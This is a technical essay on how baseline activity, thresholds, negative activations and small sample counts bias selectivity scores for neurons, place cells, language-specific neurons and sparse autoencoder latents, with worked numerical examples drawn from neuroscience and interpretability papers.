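Suppose a unit responds with 10 to one of ten inputs and with 0 to the other nine. The table shows how four scores change when the same constant is added to all ten responses. One score is the class selectivity index, which *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) credits to Morcos and colleagues. It is the highest average response to any class of inputs minus the average response to the remaining classes, divided by the sum of those two averages. Here each input is its own class.

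| Constant added | Responses | Rescaled activity fraction, S | Class selectivity index | Gini coefficient | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and nine 0s | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 11 and nine 1s | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 15 and nine 5s | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 30 and nine 20s | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5.1 |
| −0.5 | 9.5 and nine −0.5s | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.80 | 5.1 |

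In every row, the unit's response to its preferred input is 10 higher than its response to the rest. The constant cancels out of the numerator of the class selectivity index but is added twice in the denominator. S falls faster because its formula squares the mean, which includes the constant. The Gini coefficient halves when the constant equals the unit's original mean, which here is only 1.

Resting activity doesn't change kurtosis, but that is not always desirable. The row with 15 and nine 5s could come from either of two different units. One fires at 5 when the screen is blank and doesn't react to the nine inputs. The other is silent when the screen is blank and responds at 5 to each of the nine, so it is less selective. Because their ten responses are identical, both units get the same high kurtosis and the same low S. Only a recording without any stimulus can distinguish them.

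Neurophysiologists have argued over this problem for cells in the visual cortex that respond to bars at a particular angle. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, define an orientation index as the response at the preferred angle minus the response at right angles to it, divided by the preferred response. Many papers divide by the sum of the two responses instead. Mazurek and colleagues recommend a third measure, which treats the response at each angle as an arrow, adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by the total response. In their simulations, noise affected this measure much less. A cell with no preference could get an orientation index of nearly 0.5 by chance, while its arrow-based score stayed close to 0.

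All three measures depend on the background rate. Tzvetanov (2016), in *Commentary: Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, objects that such indices mix this rate with the width and height of the tuning curve, and illustrates this with two theoretical cells. Both have a bell-shaped tuning curve that rises 40 spikes per second above the background and has a standard deviation of 25 degrees. They differ only in the background, which is 10 spikes per second for the first cell and 30 for the second. With these settings, the orientation index works out at 0.80 for the first cell and 0.57 for the second. Dividing by the sum gives 0.67 and 0.40, and the arrow-based measure gives 0.40 and 0.22. The arrow-based measure, which is the most robust to noise, therefore loses the largest share of its value when the background rises.

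Mazurek and colleagues assume that experimenters have already subtracted the response to a blank screen, but not everyone does this. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, which simulates part of the visual cortex, computes the arrow-based measure from raw rates. *Enhancement and contextual modulation of visuospatial processing by thalamocollicular projections* subtracts the activity in the half-second before each stimulus and divides by the sum. Both call the result the orientation selectivity index, but Tzvetanov's cell with the background of 30 would score 0.22 by the first method and almost exactly 1 by the second.

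### Raising the threshold

A neuron fires only when its input exceeds a threshold, and raising the threshold can make the neuron look more selective even if the input stays the same. Suppose ten stimuli drive a unit with strengths of 1 through 10, and its output is the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0, S is 0.24 and the class selectivity index is 0.33. With a threshold of 5, half the stimuli produce no output and the two scores rise to 0.66 and 0.64. With a threshold of 8, they are 0.91 and 0.89. With a threshold of 9, only the strongest stimulus produces an output, and both scores reach 1.

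Using kurtosis doesn't avoid this problem. Kurtosis rises from −1.2 with a threshold of 0 to 5.1 with a threshold of 9, for the same reason that thresholded noise had high kurtosis in the earlier example. A threshold below the weakest drive only subtracts a constant from the responses, which doesn't affect kurtosis. A higher threshold also removes the differences among responses to weak stimuli, which changes the shape of the response distribution.

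Neurophysiologists call this the iceberg effect, because only the tip of the neuron's input shows in its spikes. It also narrows tuning curves. If Tzvetanov's cells fired only for input more than 20 spikes per second above their background, their response would fall to half its peak at 19 degrees from the preferred orientation instead of 29. Subtracting the background alone would not change that angle. Rolls and Tovee also applied a threshold, at the resting rate, when they set negative responses to zero, but this cannot explain the drop in the average activity fraction from 0.65 to 0.33. For a neuron that mostly responds by firing more, replacing negative responses with zero raises the activity fraction, so subtraction alone would have produced an even lower average.

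Whether this is a bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. Downstream cells receive only a neuron's spikes, and a neuron with a high threshold does spike for fewer stimuli. But the threshold doesn't affect which input pattern a unit has come to detect. All versions of the ten-stimulus unit receive the same drive and rank the stimuli that still evoke a response in the same order.

Studies that follow a network through training can have this problem. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) computes the class selectivity index at every stage of training in ResNet-50, an image classifier with ReLU units. Training changes both which pattern each unit detects and how far the unit's input is from the cut-off at zero. Either change could raise the index, so a rise alone does not show which one occurred.

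### Artificial neurons with negative values

The class selectivity index is supposed to range from 0 to 1. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* states that this holds on the condition that activations are never negative. ReLU guarantees this, but GELU, the smoother function used in many language models, does not. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives GELU's minimum output as about −0.17. The output reaches this minimum when the input is around −0.75 and rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A GELU neuron can therefore rest anywhere between −0.17 and 0, while a gated neuron's output has no such lower limit.

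Suppose a GELU neuron averages 0.1 for its favourite class and −0.05 for the others. The difference is 0.15 and the sum is 0.05, so the index, which divides the first by the second, is 3. If the average for the other classes were −0.09, the index would be 19. At −0.12 the sum turns negative and the index becomes −11, although the neuron now separates its favourite class from the others better. At exactly −0.1 the sum is zero. *Selectivity considered harmful* adds 10⁻⁷ to the denominator for units that never activate, which would make the index two million here. Orientation indices have the same weakness. Mazurek and colleagues note that theirs can exceed 1 when the response at right angles to the preferred orientation falls below the background rate.

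Researchers have dealt with out-of-range values in several ways. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors*, a study of the visual system, shows selectivity values above 1 as 1 and values below −1 as −1. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, replace the two terms in the denominator with their absolute values:

(highest class mean − overall mean) / (|highest class mean| + |overall mean| + ε)

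where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They use the mean over all classes instead of the mean over the others, which makes little difference with the thousand classes in their test images. The last column of the next table applies Rolls and Tovee's suggestion of measuring from the lowest response, taking GELU's floor of −0.17 as the lowest.

| Favourite class, other classes | Original index | Limited to ±1 | Absolute values | Measured from −0.17 |
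|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.10, −0.05 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.10, −0.12 | −11 | −1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −0.02, −0.10 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Limiting the values can reverse a preference. The neuron in the third row clearly favours the first class but gets the lowest possible score. Using absolute values prevents this and keeps the index between 0 and 1, but it gives a score of 1 to every neuron whose two averages have opposite signs. A neuron that averages 0.001 for one class and −0.001 for the rest therefore gets the same score as one that averages 5 and −0.001. Measuring from the floor gives these two neurons different scores, but it adds 0.17 to the baseline of every neuron that rests at zero.

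The absolute-value version also still depends on a neuron's resting activity. Suppose a GELU neuron's inputs are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average input is 0.5 higher for its favourite class than for the others. If the other classes have an average input of 0, their average output is 0.28, the favourite's is 0.58 and the index is 0.35. Lowering every input by 1 leaves the classes equally well separated at the input, but it changes the average outputs to −0.02 and 0.08 and raises the index to 1.

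Zhang and colleagues used the index to show that networks trained to imitate CLIP had considerably higher average selectivity than randomly initialised ones. In one of the two architectures, they scored GELU outputs. If training had lowered the typical input to those neurons, some of the increase would come from averages crossing zero. The paper does not test for this. Selectivity was also higher in trained networks of the other architecture, where the scored outputs do not come from GELU, so GELU's shape cannot be the whole explanation.

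Another option is to drop the ratio. For noisy recordings of nerve endings, *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* also divides the difference between two average responses by their pooled standard deviation. Adding a constant to every response doesn't change this index, and it still works when values are negative. Unlike the ratio indices, it depends on how variable the responses are.

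### Comparing latents with neurons

Rolls and Tovee's argument for raw rates is weaker in an artificial network. A constant in one unit's output adds a fixed amount to the input of the next layer, and a bias there can cancel it exactly. In the brain, a high resting rate makes a given response harder to detect even if later cells could subtract that rate, because spike counts fluctuate more when a neuron fires faster. An artificial neuron in normal use gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so there is less reason to count a constant offset against it.

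The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no baseline offset, because the encoder's ReLU sets inactive latents to exactly zero. This gives them an advantage over the neurons they are computed from on any selectivity index that is sensitive to the baseline.

The advantage can be very large for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on the 1 percent of tokens that carry its concept and 0.5 on all others. Its activity fraction is 0.28. A latent that reads only this neuron and has a bias of −0.5 outputs 9.5 on the same tokens and 0 elsewhere, so its activity fraction is 0.01. If the concept appeared on one token in a thousand, the figures would be 0.74 for the neuron and 0.001 for the latent. The latent only subtracts 0.5 from the neuron's output, so it detects nothing that the neuron doesn't. The class selectivity index is less affected, rising from 0.90 to 1 at either base rate, because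 it gives the concept and everything else equal weight however rare the concept is.

Real encoders usually combine many neurons, and their biases often silence weak responses as well as removing an offset. The training penalty on activity favours biases low enough to do this, which also lowers the SAE's L0, the average number of latents active per token. Silencing weak responses raises the latents' selectivity scores through the iceberg effect, so switching to kurtosis would remove the advantage they get from a zero baseline but not this one. How much each effect contributes to the difference between latents and neurons depends on the neurons' resting activity and how far their weak responses extend, so it has to be measured for each language model.

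One way to measure the effect of resting activity is to give each neuron a threshold that makes it active on as many tokens as the latent it is compared with. Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of Gemma partly did this by counting only the strongest 50 or so units in a layer as active. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 from the neuron's output and setting negative results to zero would make its scores identical to the latent's. If a gap in scores remained after the same treatment in a real model, a difference in resting level could not explain it, and the combination of neurons that the SAE had learned would be a more likely cause.

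## Units that are rarely active

The calculations so far assumed that a unit's average responses were known, but researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of recorded spikes or activations. If a unit fires only three times, at random, across many inputs, almost every input gets no response, and the unit scores as highly selective on many measures. This error shrinks as researchers record more events, so it is worst for units that are rarely active.

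### Information per spike

Neuroscientists know this problem well from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The usual score for these cells, Skaggs information, divides the surroundings into places and computes

I = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ/r̄) log₂(rᵢ/r̄)

where pᵢ is the fraction of time the animal spends in place i, rᵢ is the cell's firing rate there and r̄ is its overall average rate. Places without spikes add nothing. The result is in bits per spike, and it is 0 for a cell that fires equally everywhere. With 20 equally visited places, a cell that fires evenly in ten of them and never in the others scores 1 bit. A cell that fires in five places scores 2 bits, and a cell that fires in only one scores log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

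Suppose a cell fires at random. After its first spike, the rate in one place is 20 times the average and the rate everywhere else is zero, so the cell scores 4.3 bits, the maximum. If the second spike falls in a different place, the score drops to 3.3 bits. Ten random spikes give 1.4 bits on average, which is more than the score of the cell that fires in only half of the places. A hundred spikes give 0.14 bits and a thousand give about 0.01. Unless there are very few spikes, the average score is close to (N − 1)/(2n ln 2), where N is the number of places and n is the number of spikes.

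Dividing the map into more places makes the bias worse. *Organizing space through saccades and fixations*, a study of the hippocampus and parietal cortex, adjusts each cell's map to have as close to 200 usable places as possible. On such a map, a cell that fired only once would score 7.6 bits. The study subtracts from each cell's score its average score across 999 versions of the data in which the spikes no longer line up with the animal's behaviour.

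Some researchers multiply the score by the mean firing rate, r̄, to get bits per second. The number of spikes then cancels out of the bias, which becomes roughly (N − 1)/(2T ln 2) for a recording of T seconds. This is about the same for every cell with a fair number of spikes. But bits per second also depends on how much a cell fires, so if two cells have identical preferences and one fires twice as much, it scores twice as high.

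### The bias in mouse recordings

Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, measured the bias in nine mice running back and forth along a track. They used calcium imaging, which detects firing through a fluorescent signal and misses many spikes. Their maps have 20 places, like the example above, because they divided the track into 24 stretches and left out two at each end. On average, a place cell was active in only 27 of the 50-millisecond time bins in a 20-minute session. Twenty-seven random spikes on such a map would give a score of about 0.6 bits. One cell with clear place tuning and a high firing rate had a lower score than a cell that fired rarely and had no significant tuning.

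The true score of a real neuron is unknown, so the error was measured on simulated place cells with similar tuning and firing. For 20 minutes of simulated data, the standard formula overestimated the true score by 0.26 bits per spike on average.

Shifting the spikes in time, so that they no longer match the animal's position, and subtracting the resulting score overcorrects. The shifted spikes scatter over the whole track, while a real place cell's spikes fall in a few places, so chance unevenness raises the shifted score more than the real one. For example, a cell that fires evenly in five of 20 places has a true score of 2 bits. With 27 spikes it would score about 2.1 on average, and 27 random spikes would score 0.6, so subtraction would leave only 1.5. Dividing the difference by the spread of the shifted scores gives a z-score, but this still depends on firing rate. The spread narrows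 as a cell fires more, so more active cells get higher z-scores.

Sheintuch and colleagues instead subtract a scaled version of the shuffled score. They calculate the real score I and the shuffled score S for the full recording and for a shorter part of it, then estimate the true score as

I(full) − S(full) × [I(part) − I(full)] / [S(part) − S(full)]

The fraction is the rate at which the real score falls as data accumulate, divided by the rate at which the shuffled score falls. If the real score falls a third as fast as the shuffled one, the method subtracts a third of the shuffled score.

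Their other method, which needs no shuffling, fits the curve a + b/(1 + ct) to scores from recordings of different lengths t. It takes a, the value for unlimited data, as the estimate. An older method fits a + b/t + c/t², which goes to infinity as t approaches zero, although the real score cannot exceed log₂ N. The table gives the average errors in bits per spike. For the recorded cells, the researchers joined six sessions into one two-hour recording and used its uncorrected score as the reference for a 20-minute sample.

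| Correction | Error, simulated cells | Error, recorded cells |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the shuffled score | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Subtract a scaled shuffled score | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Older curve | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| Bounded curve | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The correction affects conclusions about the brain. Without it, information per spike fell as average firing rate rose. After correction, cells with higher peak rates carried more information per spike, which the bias can hide when there is little data.

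Many studies exclude cells below a minimum level of activity. *Neural representation of human experimenters in the bat hippocampus* requires an average of 0.2 spikes per second and at least five flights with five spikes each. *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* requires an average of at least 0.05 spikes per second and a peak of at least 0.5, and also uses a comparison with 1,000 shuffled recordings. These limits remove the cells with the most biased scores, but the scores of cells just above them are still biased. In a 20-minute recording, 0.05 spikes per second is 60 spikes, and 60 random spikes on a map of 20 places would score about 0.2 bits.

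### Orientation scores in weakly responding cells

Scores based on a unit's best response can also be too high. The orientation index described earlier compares a cell's response at its preferred angle with its response at the perpendicular angle. Experimenters usually take the preferred angle to be the one with the highest measured average response, which is likely to be high partly by luck.

Chance affects a selectivity index most when responses are weak. Suppose a cell responds equally to eight orientations, and noise gives each measured average a standard deviation of 1 spike per second. The highest of the eight averages will typically be about 1.4 above the true rate, and the response at right angles about 0.2 below it. The cell's orientation index will be roughly 0.08 if its true response is 20 spikes per second, but nearly 0.5 if it is 2, even though the cell has no preferred orientation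 in either case. The class selectivity index has the same weakness, because it also treats the class with the highest measured response as the preferred one.

*Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* simulates cells recorded for ten trials per direction, with noise of 5 spikes per second on each trial. A cell with no preference had a measured orientation index of 0.58. A selective cell with a true index of 0.77 had a measured index of 0.83, a much smaller error. This overestimation mattered less when experimenters searched for cells with an electrode while showing the animal a moving bar, because they mostly found selective cells. Modern imaging records every cell in view, including those that barely respond.

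Mazurek and colleagues then simulated 100 noisy recordings of each of 21 tuning curves, with true orientation indices from 0 to 1. The observed orientation index was a poor guide to the true one, since even a cell that scored 0 could have a true index of 0.5. The arrow-based measure was more informative. A score of 0.25 implied a true orientation index of about 0.4 to 0.7.

They advise against using the arrow-based measure to test whether a cell is selective at all, because the measure cannot be negative and noise alone makes it positive. Instead, they calculate an arrow for each trial without dividing by the total response. If the cell has no preference, these arrows point in random directions and tend to cancel. Hotelling's T², a version of the t-test for two-dimensional data, then checks whether their average differs from zero. These arrows get longer when a cell responds more strongly,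 so they can show that a preference exists but cannot rank cells by selectivity.

A cell may prefer movement one way along an axis over movement the opposite way. The recommended test for this preference projects each trial's direction vector onto the cell's preferred axis and applies an ordinary t-test to the resulting lengths. Reliable direction scores need at least eight trials when directions are tested in 45-degree steps, or four in 22.5-degree steps, and more for cells with weak responses.

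The choice of score also affects how many cells an experiment needs. With noise like that of calcium imaging, distinguishing two groups with true orientation indices of 0.5 and 0.6 takes 100 cells per group with the orientation index and 43 with the arrow-based measure. For direction indices of 0.15 and 0.25, the corresponding numbers are about 1,000 and 181.

### Kurtosis in small samples

Testing a neuron on too few inputs tends to underestimate its kurtosis, because a few unusually strong responses contribute most of the value and a small test will probably miss them. Lehky and colleagues showed this by drawing random subsets of 4 to 800 of their 806 images, 10,000 times for each size, and recalculating the kurtosis of each neuron. Average kurtosis rose with the number of images, as did the strongest response in the subset.

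The number of inputs also limits the maximum kurtosis. An on-off unit that responds to exactly one of n inputs has the highest possible kurtosis, so setting f = 1/n in the earlier formula for on-off units gives this maximum. It is −0.67 for four inputs, 95 for a hundred and 801 for 806. With four images, even a perfectly selective neuron therefore scores below 0, the value for a normal distribution. The kurtosis of normally distributed responses is also underestimated, averaging −6/(n + 1), or −1.2 for four inputs.

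The bias is larger for heavy-tailed distributions, because more of their kurtosis comes from responses that a small sample misses. In Lehky and colleagues' data, single neurons' responses had light tails. On average, a neuron's second-best image drove it 89 percent as strongly as its best, so showing more images would probably not have produced much stronger responses. Responses across the population to a single image had heavier tails, and their kurtosis rose faster as the amount of data grew.

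SAE latents can have far heavier tails. An on-off latent that is active on one token in 100,000 has a true kurtosis of about 100,000. In a test of 1,000 tokens, it has a 99 percent chance of never being active, which leaves its kurtosis undefined. If it is active once, its measured kurtosis is 995. Kurtosis values for rare latents are therefore not comparable between studies that use different amounts of text.

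Too few spikes can make a biological neuron look more selective than it is, whereas too few inputs can make it look less selective. A neuron that emits one stray spike during 806 images gets a kurtosis of 801 and a rescaled activity fraction of 1, the highest possible values of both, regardless of how it would have responded over more repetitions.

### Scores for language-specific neurons

A popular score for neurons in multilingual models turns out to be Skaggs information in another form. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, they measure the fraction of tokens rₖ on which it is active in each language k, where "active" means that its activation function gives a positive output. They divide each fraction by the sum over all languages to get a share sₖ, and then compute

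LAPE = −Σ sₖ log sₖ

LAPE ranges from 0, for a neuron active in only one language, to log L, for one equally active in all L languages.

To see the connection, treat languages as places and activation frequencies as firing rates. If each language supplies the same number of tokens, pₖ is 1/L and r̄ is the average of the rₖ, so pₖrₖ/r̄ is the share sₖ. Skaggs information becomes

I = Σ sₖ log₂(L × sₖ) = log₂ L − LAPE

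with LAPE in bits. Choosing the neurons with the lowest LAPE is therefore the same as choosing those with the highest Skaggs information. If the languages supply different amounts of text, LAPE still gives them equal weight, but the shares from smaller samples are less reliable.

LAPE also has the small-count bias. The table shows the average scores of units that are active at random. Its last column uses natural logarithms, so the maximum with seven languages is 1.95.

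| Random activations | Skaggs information, 20 places | Skaggs information, 7 languages | LAPE, 7 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32 | 2.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.37 | 1.95 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 1.94 |

Whether this matters in practice depends on the number of activations. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens in each of seven languages. Even a neuron active on one random token in a million would have about 700 activations, which would add only 0.006 bits. Most neurons are active far more often. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal LAPE uses is positive about a quarter of the time in the models it studies. With that paper's 100,000 tokens per language, an average neuron would have about 25,000 activations in each. However, activations within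 a document are not independent. If a neuron responds to one person's name, a single article could supply most of its activations, and the effective number would be much smaller than the count.

Tang and colleagues also exclude neurons that are rarely active. They select the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest LAPE, and require each neuron's activation frequency in at least one language to be above the 95th percentile of all frequencies. In their largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, the cut-off was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. Setting the neurons selected for one language to zero harmed the model's predictions mainly in that language, which is good evidence that the neurons' preferences were not due to sampling noise.

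The cut-off is far higher than it needs to be to guard against sampling error. A neuron that was active on 30 percent of French tokens and on nothing else would have a perfect LAPE of 0, based on 30 million activations, yet the filter would still exclude it. The filter removes the advantage that chance gives rarely active neurons, but it also excludes those neurons however specific they are.

Most later studies have kept this cut-off. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same percentile to remove inactive neurons "that achieve low entropy trivially", a fair description of the small-count bias. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) also uses it, to remove noisy or uninformative neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming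 languages, has cut-offs of 0.531 and 0.554 for its two models. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) doesn't restrict its analysis in this way because it looks for broader trends, which leaves it more exposed to chance results from nearly silent neurons.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, include activation frequency in the score. They subtract λ times each neuron's highest activation frequency in any language from its entropy, then select the neurons with the lowest results. If two neurons have the same entropy, the more active one therefore ranks as more language-related. This preference is deliberate, because they want neurons that take part in the model's computation as well as being specific. The frequency term doesn't correct sampling error, though, because a correction for small counts should vanish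 as the amount of text grows, and this term does not.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full distributions of a neuron's values in different languages instead of counting activations. It selects neurons whose distribution for one language, or a small group of languages, overlaps little with the rest. Between 63 and 72 percent of the English neurons it finds have a negative average value on English text. LAPE treats negative values as inactivity, so it can classify a neuron as rarely active even when the neuron carries a strong language signal. On Wikipedia text in Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the values of the neurons selected by overlap did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as replacing the values of LAPE's neurons.

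Overlap would work poorly for rare latents, however. A latent that is active on 0.1 percent of French tokens and on no others has a value of zero on 99.9 percent of French tokens and on every token in the other languages. The distributions overlap by 99.9 percent, so the method would miss a latent that LAPE scores as perfect.

### Latents with few activations

The small-count bias is a much greater danger for SAE latents than for neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, using 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages. At most 32 of the about 131,000 latents in a layer can be active on each token, so an average latent is active on about one token in 4,000, or 10 to 30 times per language. A latent active on one token in a million would be active about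 once in the whole collection, and if it is active exactly once, its LAPE is 0, the best possible score.

Andrylie and colleagues prevent this by requiring a latent to be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and at least 98 percent of the examples in some language. The 10 percent minimum is about 400 times the average activation frequency. They also require the latent's frequency in every other language to be less than half its frequency in the language where it is most active. Of about two million latents, 540 qualified. The filter fits their purpose, which was to find frequently active latents, but 540 is not an estimate of how many latents are language-specific. A latent for a French verb ending could respond only to French and still be active far too rarely to qualify. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same two minimums and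 assigns infinite entropy to latents that fail either one, which ranks them below latents that are equally active in every language.

Precision estimates have the same problem. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looks for latents that respond to slang and evaluates each as a classifier, partly by its precision, the share of its activations that fall on slang. A latent that is active only once must have a precision of 0 or 1. To avoid such estimates, the paper requires at least ten activations and activity on at least 5 percent of slang tokens. With many candidates, some latents could still reach high precision by chance after ten activations. If half of the test tokens were slang, a latent with ten random activations would have about a 1 percent chance of a precision of 0.9 or higher. If all 131,072 latents in that SAE behaved this way, about 1,400 would reach that precision. The 5 percent requirement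 should exclude most such latents when the test contains plenty of slang. The paper applies both requirements only to the classifier evaluation, after ranking all the latents by how much their activation frequency differs for slang.

Reading a few examples gives only weak evidence that a latent is monosemantic. If ten randomly chosen activations all fit the same concept, that concept could still account for as little as 74 percent of the latent's activations, at the 95 percent confidence level. With four examples, it could be as little as 47 percent. Showing that the concept accounts for more than 95 percent requires 59 examples that all fit, and a rarely active latent may not have that many in the text a researcher searches.

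Automatic tests often use only a few passages per latent. In *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which of 14 passages activate it. Ten passages are random, two contain the latent's strongest activations, and two are drawn with a probability proportional to activation strength. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that each passage is 21 tokens long. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, the chance that any of the ten random passages contains an activation is only about 2 percent, so nearly all the evidence about when it is active comes from the other four. If the second model recognises three-quarters of such passages on average, it will get all four right 32 percent of the time and two or fewer right 26 percent of the time. Averaging over many latents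 reduces this random error, so comparisons between SAEs are more reliable than a score for a single latent.

More trials help, but giving some units more trials than others can introduce another bias. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* asks a judge to pick out the one of five examples that does not activate the latent, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. Each latent gets six trials for every tenth of its activation range that contains examples, for a total of 24 to 54. A latent counts as interpretable if the judge's accuracy is at least 0.5. A latent with a true accuracy of 0.4 would reach this threshold by chance about 21 percent of the time with 24 trials, but only about 9 percent of the time with 54.

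A significance test has the opposite bias. To beat chance at the 5 percent level, a latent needs an accuracy of 0.38 with 24 trials but only 0.31 with 54, so latents with more trials pass more easily. Z-scores for place cells are biased towards cells that fire often for the same reason. The Boltz-1 study also recorded the results of such a test, which 61 of its 141 latents passed, but based its results on the 0.5 standard.

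Other evaluations leave out rare latents. *ScopeSAE* (2026) calculates its interpretability score from 100 latents drawn at random from those that pass an activation threshold and appear in enough contexts. The judge therefore doesn't have to work with too few examples, but the average covers only the latents that passed.

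## Comparing class averages and strongest responses

Sparseness scores don't depend on which inputs activate a unit. Other scores use labels, as LAPE does with languages. Researchers sort the test inputs into categories and check whether the unit responds more to one category than to the others. Three such scores come from work on image classifiers, and recent studies of language models use similar ones. Activation frequency and the category's base rate affect each of the three differently.

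### Three scores from image classifiers

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, ran about 200,000 images through two classifiers, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as bedrooms. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut out the regions responsible and asked online workers to name what these had in common. The workers also marked the images that did not fit, and a unit's precision is the share that did. About 60 percent of the units in each layer scored above 0.75. One layer of the scene classifier had 15 units for buildings and six for lamps, although the classifier was trained without object labels.

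*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with images already labelled for 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. A convolutional unit produces a map of activations across each image. For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that 0.5 percent of its activations across all images exceed, then compared the area above the threshold with the area labelled with a concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the total area in both across all images divided by the total area in either. They called a unit a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeded 0.04.

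Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index, already used above, from neuroscience. In symbols it is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. They interpret 0 as equal average activity for every class and 1 as activity for a single class only. Both readings are literally correct, but a unit can get very close to 1 without having any preference.

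### The class index of a randomly active unit

Suppose the test set has 50 images from each of 1,000 classes, and a unit activates at random, always with the same strength. If it activates only once, one class has an average above zero and the rest average zero, so the index is 1. If it activates 20 times in 20 different classes, its "preferred" class has one activation and the other 999 classes have an average of about 0.019 each. The index is then (1 − 0.019)/(1 + 0.019), or about 0.96.

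With more activations, several will fall in the same class by luck. The table shows a typical result for each activation frequency.

| Images that activate the unit | Activations in its top class | Average in each other class | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 500 (1%) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 13 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
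| 25,000 (50%) | 36 | 24.99 | 0.18 |

None of these units has any preference, so the whole range from 0.18 to 1 comes from activation frequency. A score of 0.7 would be well above chance for a unit active on half the images but below chance for one active on 1 percent. For a given activation frequency, the chance level falls as the number of images per class grows. With 720 images per class, a random unit active on 1 percent of them would score about 0.4. If activations vary in strength, the chance level is higher, because one very strong activation can raise a class's average.

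The index has another weakness when there are many classes, and larger test sets don't fix it. Suppose a unit responds with equal strength to every image of two classes out of 1,000 and is silent for the rest. Its average activation over the classes other than its top one is 1/999 of its activation for the top class, so its index is 0.998. A unit that responds in this way to 53 unrelated classes still scores 0.90. With only ten classes, a unit that responds to two of them scores 0.80. The index is therefore a poor measure of whether a unit is monosemantic when the test set has a thousand classes.

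AlexNet's units show this pattern. Gale and colleagues calculated the index for each unit's top class and its runner-up. In layer fc7, the averages were 0.848 for the top class and 0.831 for the runner-up. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan, at only 14 percent.

Activation frequency may also have affected what Morcos and colleagues concluded about selective units. They set units' outputs to zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing a unit tended to do less damage the more selective it was (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. But a rarely active unit tends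 to have a high selectivity index, and setting it to zero changes nothing for images on which it was already inactive. Frequency alone could therefore produce a negative correlation. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class, predicted the damage no better than selectivity did. Rarely active units tend to score low on mutual information, so the same effect would push its correlation with damage upwards.

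The paper also reports that batch normalisation, a training method that keeps each unit's input in a standard range, lowered the index and raised mutual information. More frequent activity would have both effects. An on-off unit active on half the images can carry up to 1 bit about the class, while one active on 1 percent can carry at most 0.08 bits. Comparing units from networks with and without batch normalisation at matched activation frequencies would show how much of the change in selectivity remains.

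### How precision and overlap depend on frequency

A unit is unlikely to score high on precision by chance. Gale and colleagues take the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly and measure precision as the share that belong to the most common class among them. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds at random will usually have two images from that class, for a score of 0.03. Human raters can choose a looser theme, so their chance level is higher and harder to calculate.

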